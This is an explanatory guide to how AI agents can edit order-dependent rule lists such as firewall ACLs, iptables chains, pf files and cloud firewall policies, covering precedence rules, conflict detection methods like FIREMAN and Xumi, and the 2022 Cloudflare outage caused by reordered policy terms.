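# How AI agents should edit rule lists in which order decides the outcome

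## Why the position of a rule changes what it does

Many computer systems make decisions by going through a list of rules. Examples include firewalls (which control what traffic may enter or leave a network), mail filters, policy engines (programs that determine who may do what in a system) and many spreadsheet formulas. A rule pairs a condition with an action, as in "traffic to port 22: permit". Individual rules are easy to write and check, but two or more can match the same input and prescribe different actions. The system then needs a precedence rule to choose between them. On most firewalls and routers, the matching rule highest in the list applies.

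People have begun to let AI agents edit these lists. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach a goal. Here the surroundings are a configuration, and the goal comes from a person's request, such as "block this address" or "let the new office in". Such a request describes the new rule but usually leaves out the existing ones, so it doesn't specify where the new rule should go.

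### Reading a list from the top

Traffic crosses a network in packets, small units of data that each carry the sender's address, the destination address and a few other details. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an access control list (ACL) as an ordered list of rules at a router interface. Each rule has a condition, which covers source and destination addresses, a protocol or port and sometimes a time range, and an action, which is permit or deny. The router compares a packet with the rules from the top down, applies the action of the first rule that matches, and stops. This is called first match, and it is common enough that *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) builds it into the definition of a policy. Other systems use different precedence rules, for instance letting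 the most specific rule win.

If a packet matches no rule, the system applies a default. According to Cisco's *IP Access List Entry Sequence Numbering*, a guide for the company's routers, every access list ends in an unwritten deny, so the router drops any packet that no rule permits. In iptables, the Linux packet filter, the default is a separate setting, which the Ubuntu manual page calls the chain's policy. An administrator sets it to accept or drop.

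Two rules overlap when at least one packet matches both. They conflict when they overlap and their actions differ. If two neighbouring rules both permit packets, an administrator can swap them without changing the outcome for any packet. If one permits and the other denies, the swap reverses the outcome for every packet that matches both, except those that an earlier rule has already matched.

Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, put first match into a formula. In slightly plainer notation, for a list of rules S₁, …, Sₙ and an input r:

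M(r) = Sᵢ, where i is the smallest index for which Sᵢ matches r.

When the first matching rule decides each input, a new rule at position k decides exactly the inputs that match it and none of the k − 1 rules above it. Moving the rule up can only add to these inputs, and moving it down can only remove some. A rule therefore decides at most the inputs its text matches, and its position determines which of those it decides.

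### An example: SSH to a group of servers

Suppose a company's router holds this list and reads it by first match:

1. Deny TCP from 203.0.113.0/24 to anywhere.
2. Permit TCP from anywhere to 10.0.5.0/24, port 443.
3. Deny TCP from anywhere to 10.0.5.128/25.
4. Deny everything.

TCP is the protocol that carries traffic such as web pages and remote logins. The number after the slash gives the size of a block of addresses: 10.0.5.0/24 covers the 256 addresses from 10.0.5.0 to 10.0.5.255, and 10.0.5.128/25 covers the upper half of them. A port number identifies the service a packet is meant for, and 443 is the port for encrypted web traffic. Rule 1 blocks a range of outside addresses. Rule 2 lets everyone else reach the servers over the web. Rule 3 protects the hosts in the upper half of the block, which run databases, and rule 4 blocks all remaining traffic.

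Order already matters in this list, before anyone adds a rule. A web connection from an ordinary address to the database host 10.0.5.200 matches both rule 2 and rule 3. Rule 2 comes first, so the connection is allowed, even though rule 3 on its own would block all TCP traffic to that host. The list doesn't show whether its author intended this.

Now a user asks an agent: "allow SSH to the servers in 10.0.5.0/24". SSH is the usual way to log in to a remote machine and type commands on it, and it runs over TCP on port 22. The request translates directly into a new rule, N:

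N. Permit TCP from anywhere to 10.0.5.0/24, port 22.

N conflicts with three of the four existing rules. It does not overlap rule 2, because the ports differ. People who edit such lists often add a new rule at the end or the top out of habit, but neither position works here.

| SSH connection | Before the edit | N at the end | N at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary address to 10.0.5.20, an ordinary server | Denied by rule 4 | Denied by rule 4 | Permitted by N |
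| Ordinary address to 10.0.5.200, a database host | Denied by rule 3 | Denied by rule 3 | Permitted by N |
| 203.0.113.9, in the blocked range, to 10.0.5.20 | Denied by rule 1 | Denied by rule 1 | Permitted by N |

On older Cisco routers, new entries could only be added at the end of a list. Cisco explains that anyone who wanted a new entry in the middle had to remove every entry below that point, type the new one and then retype the others. Sequence numbers removed the need for this, but an entry without a number still goes at the end. Cisco's *IPv4 ACLs*, a guide to more recent software, describes numbered extended lists, which still take additions only at the end. In iptables, the append command, `-A`, also adds rules at the end.

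In the example, N becomes rule 5, below a rule that matches every packet, so no packet reaches it. N is then a shadowed rule, meaning that the rules above it already decide every packet it matches. If the company had left out rule 4 and relied on the router's unwritten default deny, N would have landed just above that default. It would then have opened SSH to the ordinary servers while the blocked range and the databases stayed closed. Whether appending works can therefore depend on whether the final deny is written out as a rule.

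Inserting at the top is just as well established. The iptables insert command, `-I`, puts a rule at the head of the list unless the user gives a rule number, and Ding and colleagues call insertion at the top "the default and common practice" for ACLs. Their own system, Xumi, also inserts at the top, but only after it has checked for conflicts and prompted operators to choose which existing rules should keep their effect. With N at the top, SSH to the servers works, but it also works from the blocked range, and to the database hosts from anywhere in the world. The user mentioned neither the blocked range nor the database hosts. These are collateral changes, meaning changes the user did not ask for in how the list treats some inputs.

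If N sits at the end, the user tries to log in, fails and complains. If N sits at the top, the login succeeds and the user has no reason to look further. Ding and colleagues heard from a university network operator who resorts to deploying first and resolving conflicts when users report them. That method would catch N at the end of the list but would probably miss it at the top until someone used the opening.

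Positions between the two ends give other results again, and at least one of them may be what the user wants.

### The Cloudflare outage of June 2022

On 21 June 2022, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, took much of that traffic offline by changing the order of a list. *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022* (Strickx and Hartman, 2022) is the company's own account.

Networks use a protocol called BGP to announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. An operator controls these announcements with a policy, which is a list of rules, called terms, that the router evaluates in order. One policy at Cloudflare contained two terms that announced "site-local" addresses, which the servers in a location used to communicate with each other and to reach customers' own servers. It also contained a term named REJECT-THE-REST, which rejected everything that reached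 it.

The engineers meant to attach some informational labels to the site-local announcements. On one set of routers, the edit did only that. On the "spines", the routers that connect the data centres of a newer design, it also moved the two site-local terms from the top of the policy to the bottom, below REJECT-THE-REST. Both terms still had a sensible condition and action, but they no longer took effect, so the routers stopped announcing the site-local addresses.

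Several engineers had reviewed the change, and its ticket included a dry run and a stepped rollout. But the diff, the line-by-line record of what an edit alters, showed the move only as exclamation marks in front of the terms that had changed places. Strickx and Hartman admit that at first glance it could pass for the harmless version. The rollout started at 03:56 UTC in locations with the older design, where the change did no damage, so two and a half hours without trouble there provided no evidence about the spines.

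At 06:27 the change reached the spines and 19 locations went down. They made up 4% of Cloudflare's network, but they were its busiest, and the outage affected half of all requests. Engineers also needed the missing routes to reach those locations, so they had to use emergency access. They found the cause by 06:58, but the repair took until 07:42, partly because they overwrote each other's corrections and the fault kept coming back.

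People and their automation made this error, without any AI agent. An unclear request didn't cause it, since nobody had wanted the terms to move. The outage still shows that correct rules in the wrong order can do as much harm as wrong rules, and that experienced reviewers can miss the reordering even when it is in front of them. Cloudflare's list of remedies included redesigning the policy to prevent accidental misordering.

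### The priority that the request leaves out

Writing N is the easy part of the SSH task. Mondal and colleagues tested a system, Clarify, in which a language model writes each new rule without regard to the rest of the list, and a separate component then asks the user questions to find out where the rule belongs. They used 14 route maps for three routers in a made-up network. A route map is an ordered list of rules that decides which routes a router accepts or announces, and with what attributes. GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote every rule correctly at the first attempt, but the user still had to settle a question of placement 17 times. The test was small and the lists were short, as Mondal and colleagues acknowledge, but it measured the writing of rules separately from their placement.

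A more capable model will also write N correctly, but it will be no better able to infer the priority from the request, because the request doesn't include it. A user who counts the database hosts among "the servers in 10.0.5.0/24" would type the same sentence as one who doesn't. The priority may be recorded elsewhere, in a comment beside rule 3 or in an old change ticket, and a more capable model should be better at finding it. If nobody has written it down, only the user can supply it.

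General advice on ordering doesn't settle whether N should go above or below rule 3. Cisco recommends placing more specific references to a network before more general ones. Going by addresses alone, that would put rule 3 first, because it covers half as many destinations as N. But N is more specific in its ports, since it matches only one and rule 3 matches all of them. Neither rule contains the other, so someone has to decide whether addresses or ports matter more before the advice can be applied.

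This affects how to interpret high scores on configuration benchmarks. In *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents configured emulated networks of several devices, and the best combination of model and settings passed 85% of 480 tasks. Human reviewers had checked beforehand that each task's stated intent was unambiguous, which is sensible for a benchmark but means that the score measures how well agents carry out a complete specification. The tests for unwanted behaviour cover only what a task explicitly prohibits. If the SSH request were a task in this benchmark, an agent that put N at the top could get full marks.

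*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network operations, names rule overlap and priority conflicts as the most common source of ambiguity in operators' requests. In these cases the intent "does not specify precedence even though the configuration must". This is a judgement from the literature, not a count of real requests, so it gives only a rough idea of how often an agent would meet the problem.

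Mondal and colleagues counted overlaps in real lists. Of 237 ACLs in the wide-area network of a large cloud provider, 69 contained at least one overlap and 48 contained more than 20. On a university campus with 11,088 ACLs, 37.7% contained conflicting rules. In many of those conflicts, one rule's condition lies entirely inside the other's, as with a permit for one machine above a general deny. Excluding these simple conflicts lowers the campus figure to about 18.6%. In the SSH example, the conflict between N and rule 4 is simple, and anyone who asks for SSH plainly wants N to win. The conflicts with rules 1 and 3 are harder because neither condition contains the other.

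## Establishing how the system chooses between matching rules

The SSH example assumed that the router applies the first rule that matches. On another product, the same lines in the same order could open every server or none, so an agent needs to know the precedence rule before it can compare placements.

### Five families of precedence rule

Cisco's ACLs and iptables use first match, so moving a rule up gives it more priority.

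By contrast, pf, the packet filter of the OpenBSD operating system, uses the last matching rule. According to its configuration manual page, *pf.conf*, pf goes through the rules from first to last, and the last one that matches determines whether the packet is blocked or passed. Broad rules therefore belong at the top with their exceptions below, and the simplest way to block everything by default is to start the file with `block all`. If a packet matches a rule with the keyword `quick`, however, pf applies that rule and skips the rest of the list. A file in which every rule has the keyword works by first match, so an agent has to look for `quick` on each line.

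Git, a program that tracks versions of files, also follows the last matching pattern in its `.gitignore` files, which list what it should leave untracked. A line that starts with `!` brings back files that an earlier line excluded. But according to Git's documentation, no pattern can bring back a file if its parent directory is excluded. If the list contains `logs/`, adding `!logs/keep.txt` at the end has no effect, because Git doesn't look inside the excluded directory.

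Other systems attach a number to each rule. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a network security group holds firewall rules numbered from 100 to 4096. According to Microsoft, Azure processes lower numbers first and stops at the first match. An agent that reads the rules from an exported file therefore has to sort them by number before reasoning about them. Google Cloud's firewall rules also have priority numbers, and lower numbers take precedence.

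Routers forward each packet using the most specific matching route, a method called longest-prefix matching. For a packet to 10.0.5.200, a route to the prefix 10.0.5.128/25 beats a route to 10.0.5.0/24, wherever the two appear in the table. This works because when two different prefixes contain the same address, one always lies inside the other. Firewall rules can overlap without one containing the other, as N and rule 3 showed.

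In Windows Firewall, a block rule overrides an allow rule. Microsoft's *Windows Firewall rules* states that more specific rules override less specific ones, except where there is an explicit block, so specificity can only decide between rules with the same action. Administrators can't assign an order. They may also find block rules that nobody meant to write, because Windows creates them for a program if a user cancels the prompt that appears when it first tries to communicate. An allow rule that an agent adds later won't help until someone deletes those block rules.

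Even a "deny wins" system can have exceptions. Microsoft's *Order of Windows Firewall with Advanced Security Rules Evaluation* (2009), which covers Windows 7 and other versions of that period, describes "authenticated bypass" rules. These let named computers or users through a block if they prove their identity cryptographically.

Some systems outside networking, such as cloud permission policies and spreadsheet formulas, choose between matching rules in the same ways. Some mail filters instead run the actions of several matching rules on one message.

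### The SSH list under three precedence rules

Suppose an agent appends N, the rule that permits SSH to 10.0.5.0/24, to the four-rule list from the example. The only other change is to the precedence rule.

| SSH connection | First match | Last match | Deny wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary address to 10.0.5.20, an ordinary server | Denied by rule 4 | Permitted by N | Denied by rule 4 |
| Ordinary address to 10.0.5.200, a database host | Denied by rule 3 | Permitted by N | Denied by rules 3 and 4 |
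| 203.0.113.9, in the blocked range, to 10.0.5.20 | Denied by rule 1 | Permitted by N | Denied by rules 1 and 4 |

Under last match, a rule at the end of the list takes precedence over all others, so appending N has the same effect as inserting it at the top on a router. If the agent puts N at the top instead, the system denies all three connections. If deny rules override allow rules, N's position makes no difference.

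Rule 4 denies everything, so under last match or deny wins it would also have blocked the web traffic that rule 2 is meant to permit, even before the edit. If the company's websites are reachable, that is some evidence that the system uses first match.

An administrator moving this list to Windows would leave out rule 4 and rely on the default block. N would then open SSH to the ordinary servers only, as it would on the router without rule 4. But rule 3 would also start to block web connections to the databases, which the router permits. If the user wanted SSH to the databases, the agent would have to narrow or remove rule 3, because no placement of N could provide that access.

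### Ties and rules that don't end the search

Azure doesn't accept two rules with the same priority and direction, so an agent that picks a number already in use gets an error. In Google Cloud, two of a network's own firewall rules can share a priority. Google Cloud's *Evaluation order for firewall policies and rules* explains that if one allows a packet and the other denies it, the deny applies. If an agent gave N the same number as a conflicting deny rule, SSH would be blocked and the agent wouldn't get an error.

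Some rules match a packet without deciding what happens to it. In iptables, a rule with the LOG target records the packet and evaluation continues at the next rule, according to Debian's *libxt_LOG.man*. The manual advises logging refused packets with two rules that have the same condition, first LOG and then DROP. If an agent inserts N between them, any packets that N accepts will still be logged as refused. In pf, `match` rules can set options on a packet without changing whether it is blocked or passed. Cisco's Secure Firewall has Monitor rules, which also let evaluation continue. An agent shouldn't treat any of these rules as shadowing the ones below them.

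In iptables, a list of rules is called a chain, and a rule can also make a packet jump to another chain. According to the Linux manual page *iptables(8)*, a RETURN in that second chain sends the packet back to the next rule in the calling chain. A packet can therefore pass through several chains before a rule determines what happens to it, and an agent that reads only the main chain may miss that rule.

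### Several lists in sequence

On many systems, more than one list applies to the same packet. nftables, the successor to iptables, lets an administrator attach several chains to one processing point, each with its own priority. Within each chain, the first verdict counts. However, the nftables wiki's *Configuring chains* warns that an accept isn't necessarily final, because the packet then enters any later chain at that point, whereas a drop in any chain takes effect at once. In the wiki's example, one chain accepts SSH and a later one has no rules and a default of drop, so the system drops every SSH packet. If two chains have the same priority, nftables doesn't guarantee which one runs first.

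Google Cloud evaluates policies set for the whole organisation first, then those for its folders, and only later the rules of the individual network. An allow or deny at any level ends the evaluation, while the `goto_next` action passes the packet to the next level. If the organisation's policy denies SSH, N in the network's own rules never takes effect, whatever its number. Newer "network firewall policies" come after the network's classic rules by default. A setting on the network can put them before those rules, and an agent that reads only the rules won't see that setting.

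In Cisco's Secure Firewall, a policy can inherit rules from a parent policy. According to Cisco's *Access control rule order*, rules in the parent's Mandatory section come before the local rules, and rules in its Default section come after them. Rule 1 is the first rule of the outermost policy. An agent that puts N at the top of the local policy therefore puts it below every rule in the parent's Mandatory section.

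In Git, a `.gitignore` file in a subdirectory overrides one higher up. On Windows, an administrator can stop a machine from adding locally written rules to the centrally managed ones. An agent working on that machine would then need a change to the central policy.

### Defaults and editing commands

| System | If none of the administrator's rules match | Where a new rule goes |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco router ACL | Deny | At the end, unless it has a sequence number |
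| iptables | The chain's policy, accept or drop | At the end with `-A`; at the top with `-I`, unless it has a rule number |
| pf | Pass | Where the editor writes it in the file |
| `.gitignore` | Don't ignore the file | Where the editor writes it in the file |
| Azure | Allow inbound traffic from the same virtual network; deny it from the internet | At the number the editor gives |
| Google Cloud | Deny inbound traffic to a virtual machine; allow outbound | At its priority number |
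| Windows Firewall | Block inbound traffic; allow outbound | Nowhere in particular, since rules have no order |

Other makers' equipment also appends new rules by default. Extreme Networks' *Inserting an ACL Rule* shows an administrator using the `insert before` command to add a deny to a list that ends in "permit everything". Without that command, the deny would have gone after the general permit and been shadowed by it.

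A default rule can also already do what the user asked for. Google Cloud's *VPC firewall rules* lists a priority 65534 rule in the default network that allows SSH from any address. An agent asked to "allow SSH" there may find that SSH already works, including to machines the user would rather keep closed.

### From the product name to a probe

The agent should first find out which engine enforces the rules, since it may not be the program in which people edit them. Cisco's Secure Workload, for example, can enforce its policies through the firewall on each machine. Cisco's *Effective Setting and Mixed-List Policies* gives an example in which rule 1 allows web traffic to one address and rule 3 blocks the range around it. On Windows, the block takes precedence and the address is unreachable, even though the list looks as if the first matching rule should apply.

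The choice between matching rules can also depend on the system's version and settings. `iptables -V` prints the program's version and the kernel interface it uses, and that interface determines which tracing tool will work. An old 3Com switch manual on ManualsLib describes a setting that changes an ACL from the configured order to a "depth-first" order that the device calculates.

Once the agent knows the product, version and settings, it can read the documentation for them. It should look up which rule takes precedence, how the system breaks ties, which rules don't end evaluation, which other lists apply, what the default action is and how the editing command behaves.

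The agent should then export the rules as the engine applies them. For iptables, `-S` prints them in full. The more familiar `-L` omits details such as the network interface unless the user adds `-v`, so a rule that accepts only the machine's traffic to itself can look like one that accepts everything. Google Cloud can show all the rules that affect a given machine, including inherited ones. An entry's sequence number may not show when it is processed. According to a University of Tartu course text, Cisco routers reorder the single-host entries in a standard ACL to speed up searching.

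Documentation can be wrong, and the agent can misread it. In *Correction to nftables wiki*, Pond (2020) asked the developers to fix a sentence beside the example of the two chains. According to that sentence, changing the priority would make the system drop all packets. Pond attached a set of rules to show that the system drops them at either priority, and the wiki now describes this correctly.

The agent can guard against such errors with a probe, a test input that matches at least two rules with different actions and whose result depends on which precedence rule the system uses. In the original four-rule list, a web connection from an ordinary address to 10.0.5.200 is a better probe than an SSH connection from the blocked range, which matches only rules that deny it. Under first match, rule 2 would permit the web connection, while last match and deny wins would both refuse it. If the connection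 is refused, the agent still has to distinguish last match from deny wins, and no input can do that while the list ends in a rule that denies everything. The agent could load a copy of the list on a test machine, move rule 2 to the end and try the connection again. Last match would then permit it, and deny wins would refuse it.

An agent learns more from a tool that shows which rule decided the outcome than from success or failure alone. For example, `git check-ignore -v` followed by a path prints the deciding pattern, with its source file and line number. According to Git's manual, the output keeps a pattern's leading `!`, so a printed line can mean that Git does not ignore the path. The command changes nothing, so it is well suited to testing rules.

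Tracing in iptables takes more care because someone must first add a TRACE rule to the live firewall. According to Debian's *libxt_TRACE.man*, the TRACE target makes the kernel report every rule a packet matches. On systems where iptables runs on top of nftables, `xtables-monitor --trace` displays these reports. In a sample from its manual page, *xtables-monitor(8)*, a packet reaches the end of the INPUT chain without matching any rule, and the chain's policy drops it. The agent needs permission to add the TRACE rule, should limit it to the test traffic and should remove it afterwards.

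If the probe is real traffic, it must open a new connection. By default, pf passes packets on an existing connection without checking them against the rules, and in Azure new rules don't affect connections that are already open. An SSH session can therefore stay open after an edit that blocks new logins.

### When the agent can't confirm

If an agent lacks permission to run a trace, or finds documentation only for a different version, it can work out what each remaining candidate precedence rule would do with the edit. If the new rule conflicts with no existing rule in any list that applies, every precedence rule in the five families gives the same result, and the agent doesn't need to know which one the system uses. It does need to know for N, because first match and last match give opposite answers for all three connections.

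In that case the agent should leave the live configuration alone and give the user a draft of the edit, along with the precedence rule it assumed, the product and version it found, and what it couldn't confirm. It shouldn't default to the precedence rule of the product it knows best. It should also include a probe and its expected result, such as "a web connection to 10.0.5.200 should succeed if this firewall uses first match". Someone with access can run the probe in a minute, and the agent can continue from the result.

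## Finding the existing rules that a new rule collides with

Once an agent knows how the system chooses between matching rules, it can work out which existing rules a new rule would collide with, and on which inputs. A careful reader can find N's three conflicts in the SSH list by eye, but that is unrealistic for a list of hundreds of rules written by different administrators over many years.

### Four ways in which two rules interact

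*Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) describes four main "anomalies" between two rules in a first-match list. Every rule in the examples applies to TCP from any source.

| Anomaly | Earlier rule | Later rule | Effect | Classed as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Deny to 10.0.5.0/24 | Permit to 10.0.5.20, port 22 | The later rule never applies | Error |
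| Generalization | Permit to 10.0.5.20, port 22 | Deny to 10.0.5.0/24 | The earlier rule is an exception to the later one | Warning |
| Correlation | Permit to 10.0.5.0/24, port 22 | Deny to 10.0.5.128/25 | The rules share some packets, and their order decides those | Warning |
| Redundancy | Permit to 10.0.5.0/24, port 22 | Permit to 10.0.5.20, port 22 | Removing the later rule changes nothing | Error |

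The shadowing and generalization examples contain the same two rules in opposite orders. Putting the narrow permit first is a normal way to write an exception, so generalization is only a warning. In the shadowing example, the broad deny comes first and the permit has no effect, which its author almost certainly didn't intend. Correlation may also be deliberate, but neither rule's text shows what should happen to packets that match both.

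The type of collision can therefore depend on where an agent puts the new rule, N. If N goes below rule 4, "deny everything", rule 4 shadows it, but if N goes above rule 4, it is an exception to that rule. N is correlated with rules 1 and 3 in either order.

Al-Shaer and colleagues class redundancy as an error because extra rules slow the firewall down. An agent shouldn't take that as permission to tidy up. Rule 3 in the SSH list is redundant, since rule 4 would deny every packet that rule 3 now denies. Deleting it would change nothing today, but it is the only sign in the list that someone wanted to protect the database hosts. If an agent deleted it and later added N above rule 4, SSH to the databases would open, and neither of the two conflicts left to report, with rules 1 and 4, would single out the database hosts. (Rule 1 isn't redundant, even though rule 4 covers all its packets too.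 Without it, rule 2 would let the blocked range reach the web servers.)

Not everyone uses these names the same way. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* describes generalization as a less specific rule masking a more specific one, which is closer to what Al-Shaer and colleagues call shadowing. An agent that relies on warnings from an analysis tool should look up how the tool defines these names.

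### Comparing two rules field by field

Al-Shaer and colleagues determine how two rules relate by comparing them one field at a time: protocol, source address, source port, destination address and destination port. In each field, one rule's value is the same as, narrower than, wider than or separate from the other's. Here is N compared with the four existing rules, leaving out the source port, which none of them restricts.

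| N's value compared with | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Same | Same | Same | Narrower |
| Source address | Wider | Same | Same | Same |
| Destination address | Narrower | Same | Wider | Narrower |
| Destination port | Narrower | Separate | Narrower | Narrower |
| Result | Partial overlap | No overlap | Partial overlap | N lies inside rule 4 |

If two rules have no values in common in even one field, they don't overlap, because no packet can match both. If the new rule is narrower in some fields and the same in the rest, it lies inside the other rule. If it is narrower in one field and wider in another, each rule matches some packets that the other doesn't.

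Unlike address prefixes, port ranges can overlap partly, as 20–25 and 22–30 do. Al-Shaer and colleagues deal with this by splitting rules first. A rule for ports 20–25 becomes one rule for 20–21, which doesn't overlap 22–30, and another for 22–25, which lies inside that range.

The agent then has to compare the full actions of the rules that overlap, because two route-map rules may both permit a route and still conflict if they attach different attributes to it.

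### Several rules that shadow another together

Comparing rules in pairs can miss a rule that never applies. Yuan, Mai and colleagues give an example in *FIREMAN* (2006), which presents a tool for analysing firewall configurations. These are three of its rules, with their original numbers:

- 1: deny TCP from 10.1.1.0/25
- 3: deny TCP from 10.1.1.128/25
- 5: accept TCP from 10.1.1.0/24

Rules 1 and 3 each deny half of the addresses in rule 5. A pairwise check would report two generalizations, as if each deny were an ordinary exception to the broader accept. But together the two denies cover every address in rule 5, so rule 5 never accepts anything.

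FIREMAN avoids this by going through the list from the top and tracking the sets of packets accepted so far, denied so far and still remaining. At each rule, it compares the rule's condition with the remaining packets.

1. If all the packets that the rule matches remain, no earlier rule interferes with it.
2. If none remain, the rule never applies. For an accept rule, FIREMAN then checks what happened to its packets. If earlier rules denied them all, the rule is shadowed, and if earlier rules accepted them all, it is redundant.
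3. If only some remain, the rule applies to those, and FIREMAN looks for correlations and generalizations.

It then moves the packets that the rule decides from the remaining set to the accepted or denied set. When it reaches rule 5 in the example, the denied set already includes all TCP traffic from 10.1.1.0/24.

Yuan and colleagues ran FIREMAN on three real configurations with 379 rules in total. It found 16 inconsistencies, all in the largest configuration, which had 249 rules in seven ACLs. They argue that it finds every misconfiguration that fits their definitions and reports no false ones. But it can only warn about correlations and generalizations, because its developers don't know what the administrator intended. An AI agent given only the rule list has the same limitation.

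### The packets that each rule really decides

The packets that a rule takes out of the remaining set are its effective match set. If Pₖ is the set of packets that match rule k, then under first match the effective match set is

Eₖ = Pₖ − (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₖ₋₁).

Ding and colleagues call these packets "truly-matched flows". Their system, Xumi, compares a new rule with these flows rather than with each existing rule's full condition, which a simpler method would use. The table shows this comparison for the SSH list. "Elsewhere" means any address outside 203.0.113.0/24.

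| Rule | What it really decides | The part that N also matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deny | All TCP from 203.0.113.0/24 | SSH from 203.0.113.0/24 to 10.0.5.0/24 |
| 2. Permit | TCP from elsewhere to 10.0.5.0/24, port 443 | None |
| 3. Deny | TCP from elsewhere to 10.0.5.128/25, every port except 443 | SSH from elsewhere to 10.0.5.128/25 |
| 4. Deny | Everything else | SSH from elsewhere to 10.0.5.0/25 |

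The three parts in the last column don't overlap, and together they cover everything N matches. For each rule, the agent now knows exactly which packets depend on whether N or that rule takes precedence: the blocked range, the database hosts and the ordinary servers.

Comparing N with the rules' full conditions would have given a less clear answer. Rule 4's full condition covers all of N. N's overlap with rule 3's full condition includes SSH from the blocked range to the databases, which rule 1 already denies.

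A new rule may only appear to conflict with an existing one, because an earlier rule already decides the same connections. Suppose the user asks the agent to block web connections from 203.0.113.0/24 to the servers. Rule 2 permits web connections from anywhere, but rule 1 already denies the ones the user wants to block. The new rule therefore doesn't conflict with rule 2, and the agent can tell the user that the block is already in place.

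Xumi also uses routing paths to rule out false conflicts. An organisation may have ACLs on hundreds of router interfaces, but a packet crosses only a few of them. If a new rule permits traffic between two data centres, Xumi looks up the routing paths between them and discards conflicts on interfaces outside those paths, because a deny there doesn't affect the traffic.

In FIREMAN, by contrast, Yuan and colleagues assume that traffic may take any path the network's wiring allows, because routes change when links fail and attackers can inject false routing messages. It is safer for an agent to list separately any conflicts on paths that are not currently in use. A deny rule on a backup path usually has no effect, but when the main link fails, it will block the traffic the new rule allows.

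To measure accuracy, Ding and colleagues counted the existing rules for which a method found exactly the right set of conflicting traffic. On the SSH list, comparing full conditions would score two out of four, with the right answer for rules 1 and 2 and the wrong one for rules 3 and 4. Averaged over three test networks, Xumi's accuracy was:

- 3.33 times that of comparing full conditions;
- 2.23 times that of a version that checked paths but ignored earlier rules;
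- 1.15 times that of a version that considered earlier rules but ignored paths.

Ding and colleagues used synthetic networks and generated the existing rules at random, so these ratios are a poor guide to any real network. Random rules probably overlap in ways that rules written by people don't. A more informative result is that earlier rules mattered more as the lists grew. With 2,000 rules per list on the campus network, Xumi was 16.2 times as accurate as the simple method.

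The formula assumes first match, but an agent can use it with most other precedence rules if it first rearranges a copy of the list. If the rules have priority numbers, the agent sorts by those. If the last match wins, it reverses the list. In pf, where a matching `quick` rule ends the search, it puts the `quick` rules first in their original order, then the remaining rules in reverse. If deny rules override permits, it moves all the denies above the permits. Chains that jump to each other, as in iptables, take more work. FIREMAN traces each possible route through the chains and treats it as a separate list.

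### Exact answers without trying every packet

The five fields take up 104 bits in an IPv4 packet, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. No tool can try them all, so exact methods calculate with whole sets of packets.

FIREMAN stores each set of packets as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests a packet's bits in a fixed order, branches on each 0 or 1, and ends in "yes" or "no". The diagram leaves out tests that don't affect the answer. For example, the blocks 10.1.1.0/25 and 10.1.1.128/25 differ only in the 25th bit of the address, so when FIREMAN combines them, it drops the test of that bit and gets the diagram for 10.1.1.0/24. Because the order of bits is fixed, two conditions that match the same packets always produce the same diagram, even if they are written differently. FIREMAN can therefore detect at once that no packets remain for rule 5.

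An agent can also answer these questions with a constraint solver. The agent writes the conditions as logical formulas and asks, for instance, for a packet that matches N and rule 3 but neither rule 1 nor rule 2. The solver either returns one, such as an SSH packet from 198.51.100.7 to 10.0.5.200, or proves that none exists. A returned packet gives the user a concrete example of the conflict.

Researchers have applied solvers to cloud permission policies as well as firewalls. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, encode policies as formulas and check whether two of them allow the same requests. The two policies are equivalent if the solver finds no request that only one of them allows.

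These calculations are fast enough for an agent to run before every edit. Xumi, which represents traffic as long strings of bits, needed about 0.2 seconds to check one new rule against a list of 2,000 on the campus network. On its largest network, about six times the size of a typical cloud provider's, the same check took more than five minutes per list. Agents can also use existing tools for the analysis. Mondal and colleagues used Batfish, which analyses network configurations and can search a filter for packets that meet given conditions.

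### How often real lists contain overlaps

Mondal and colleagues produced the ACL counts mentioned earlier with an extension they wrote for Batfish. They also ran it on routing policies, where they found overlaps less often.

| Lists examined | Share with overlaps | Lists with more than 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 237 cloud ACLs | 69 (29%) | 48 |
| 800 cloud route policies | 140 (17.5%) | 3 |
| 11,088 campus ACLs | 37.7%, counting only conflicts | 27% of those with conflicts |
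| 169 campus route maps | 2 (1.2%) | None |

Most cloud ACLs had no overlaps, but of those with any, more than two thirds had over 20. One ACL, which filtered traffic entering from outside, had over 100 pairs of overlapping rules. An agent that has edited a dozen simple lists without trouble may still find many overlaps in the next one.

The lower campus figure, about 18.6%, is the better estimate of how many lists already contain the kind of conflict that N has with rules 1 and 3. It leaves out the simple conflicts, which are generalizations or shadowing, so the conflicts it counts are mostly correlations.

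The rows aren't fully comparable. For route maps, Mondal and colleagues counted every overlap, whether or not the actions differed, because one map can hand a route on to another. They describe the result as an upper bound. However, the cloud's routers often applied several route maps in sequence, and these can also overlap with each other. All the figures describe rules already in the lists, so they don't give the chance that a particular edit will cause a conflict. A broad new rule can collide with existing rules even in a list that had no overlaps.

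### Whether a model can find the overlaps by reading

A language model could read the list instead of doing the set calculations. Vatsa and colleagues tested how well models apply rules this way, using 587 policies from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. For each policy, the models predicted whether it would allow or deny each of 20 requests. Half of the requests should have been allowed, so guessing would score 50%. Reasoning models scored between 59.1% and 67.9%.

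The best of them, Grok 3, dates from early 2025, so we can infer little about current models from these scores. The test didn't involve order either, because in AWS a deny overrides an allow. When Grok 3 explained a policy in words and then rebuilt it from its own explanation, the result was equivalent to the original 93.7% of the time. Yet it misjudged about a third of the requests. An agent's fluent summary of a rule list is therefore weak evidence that it has found the overlaps.

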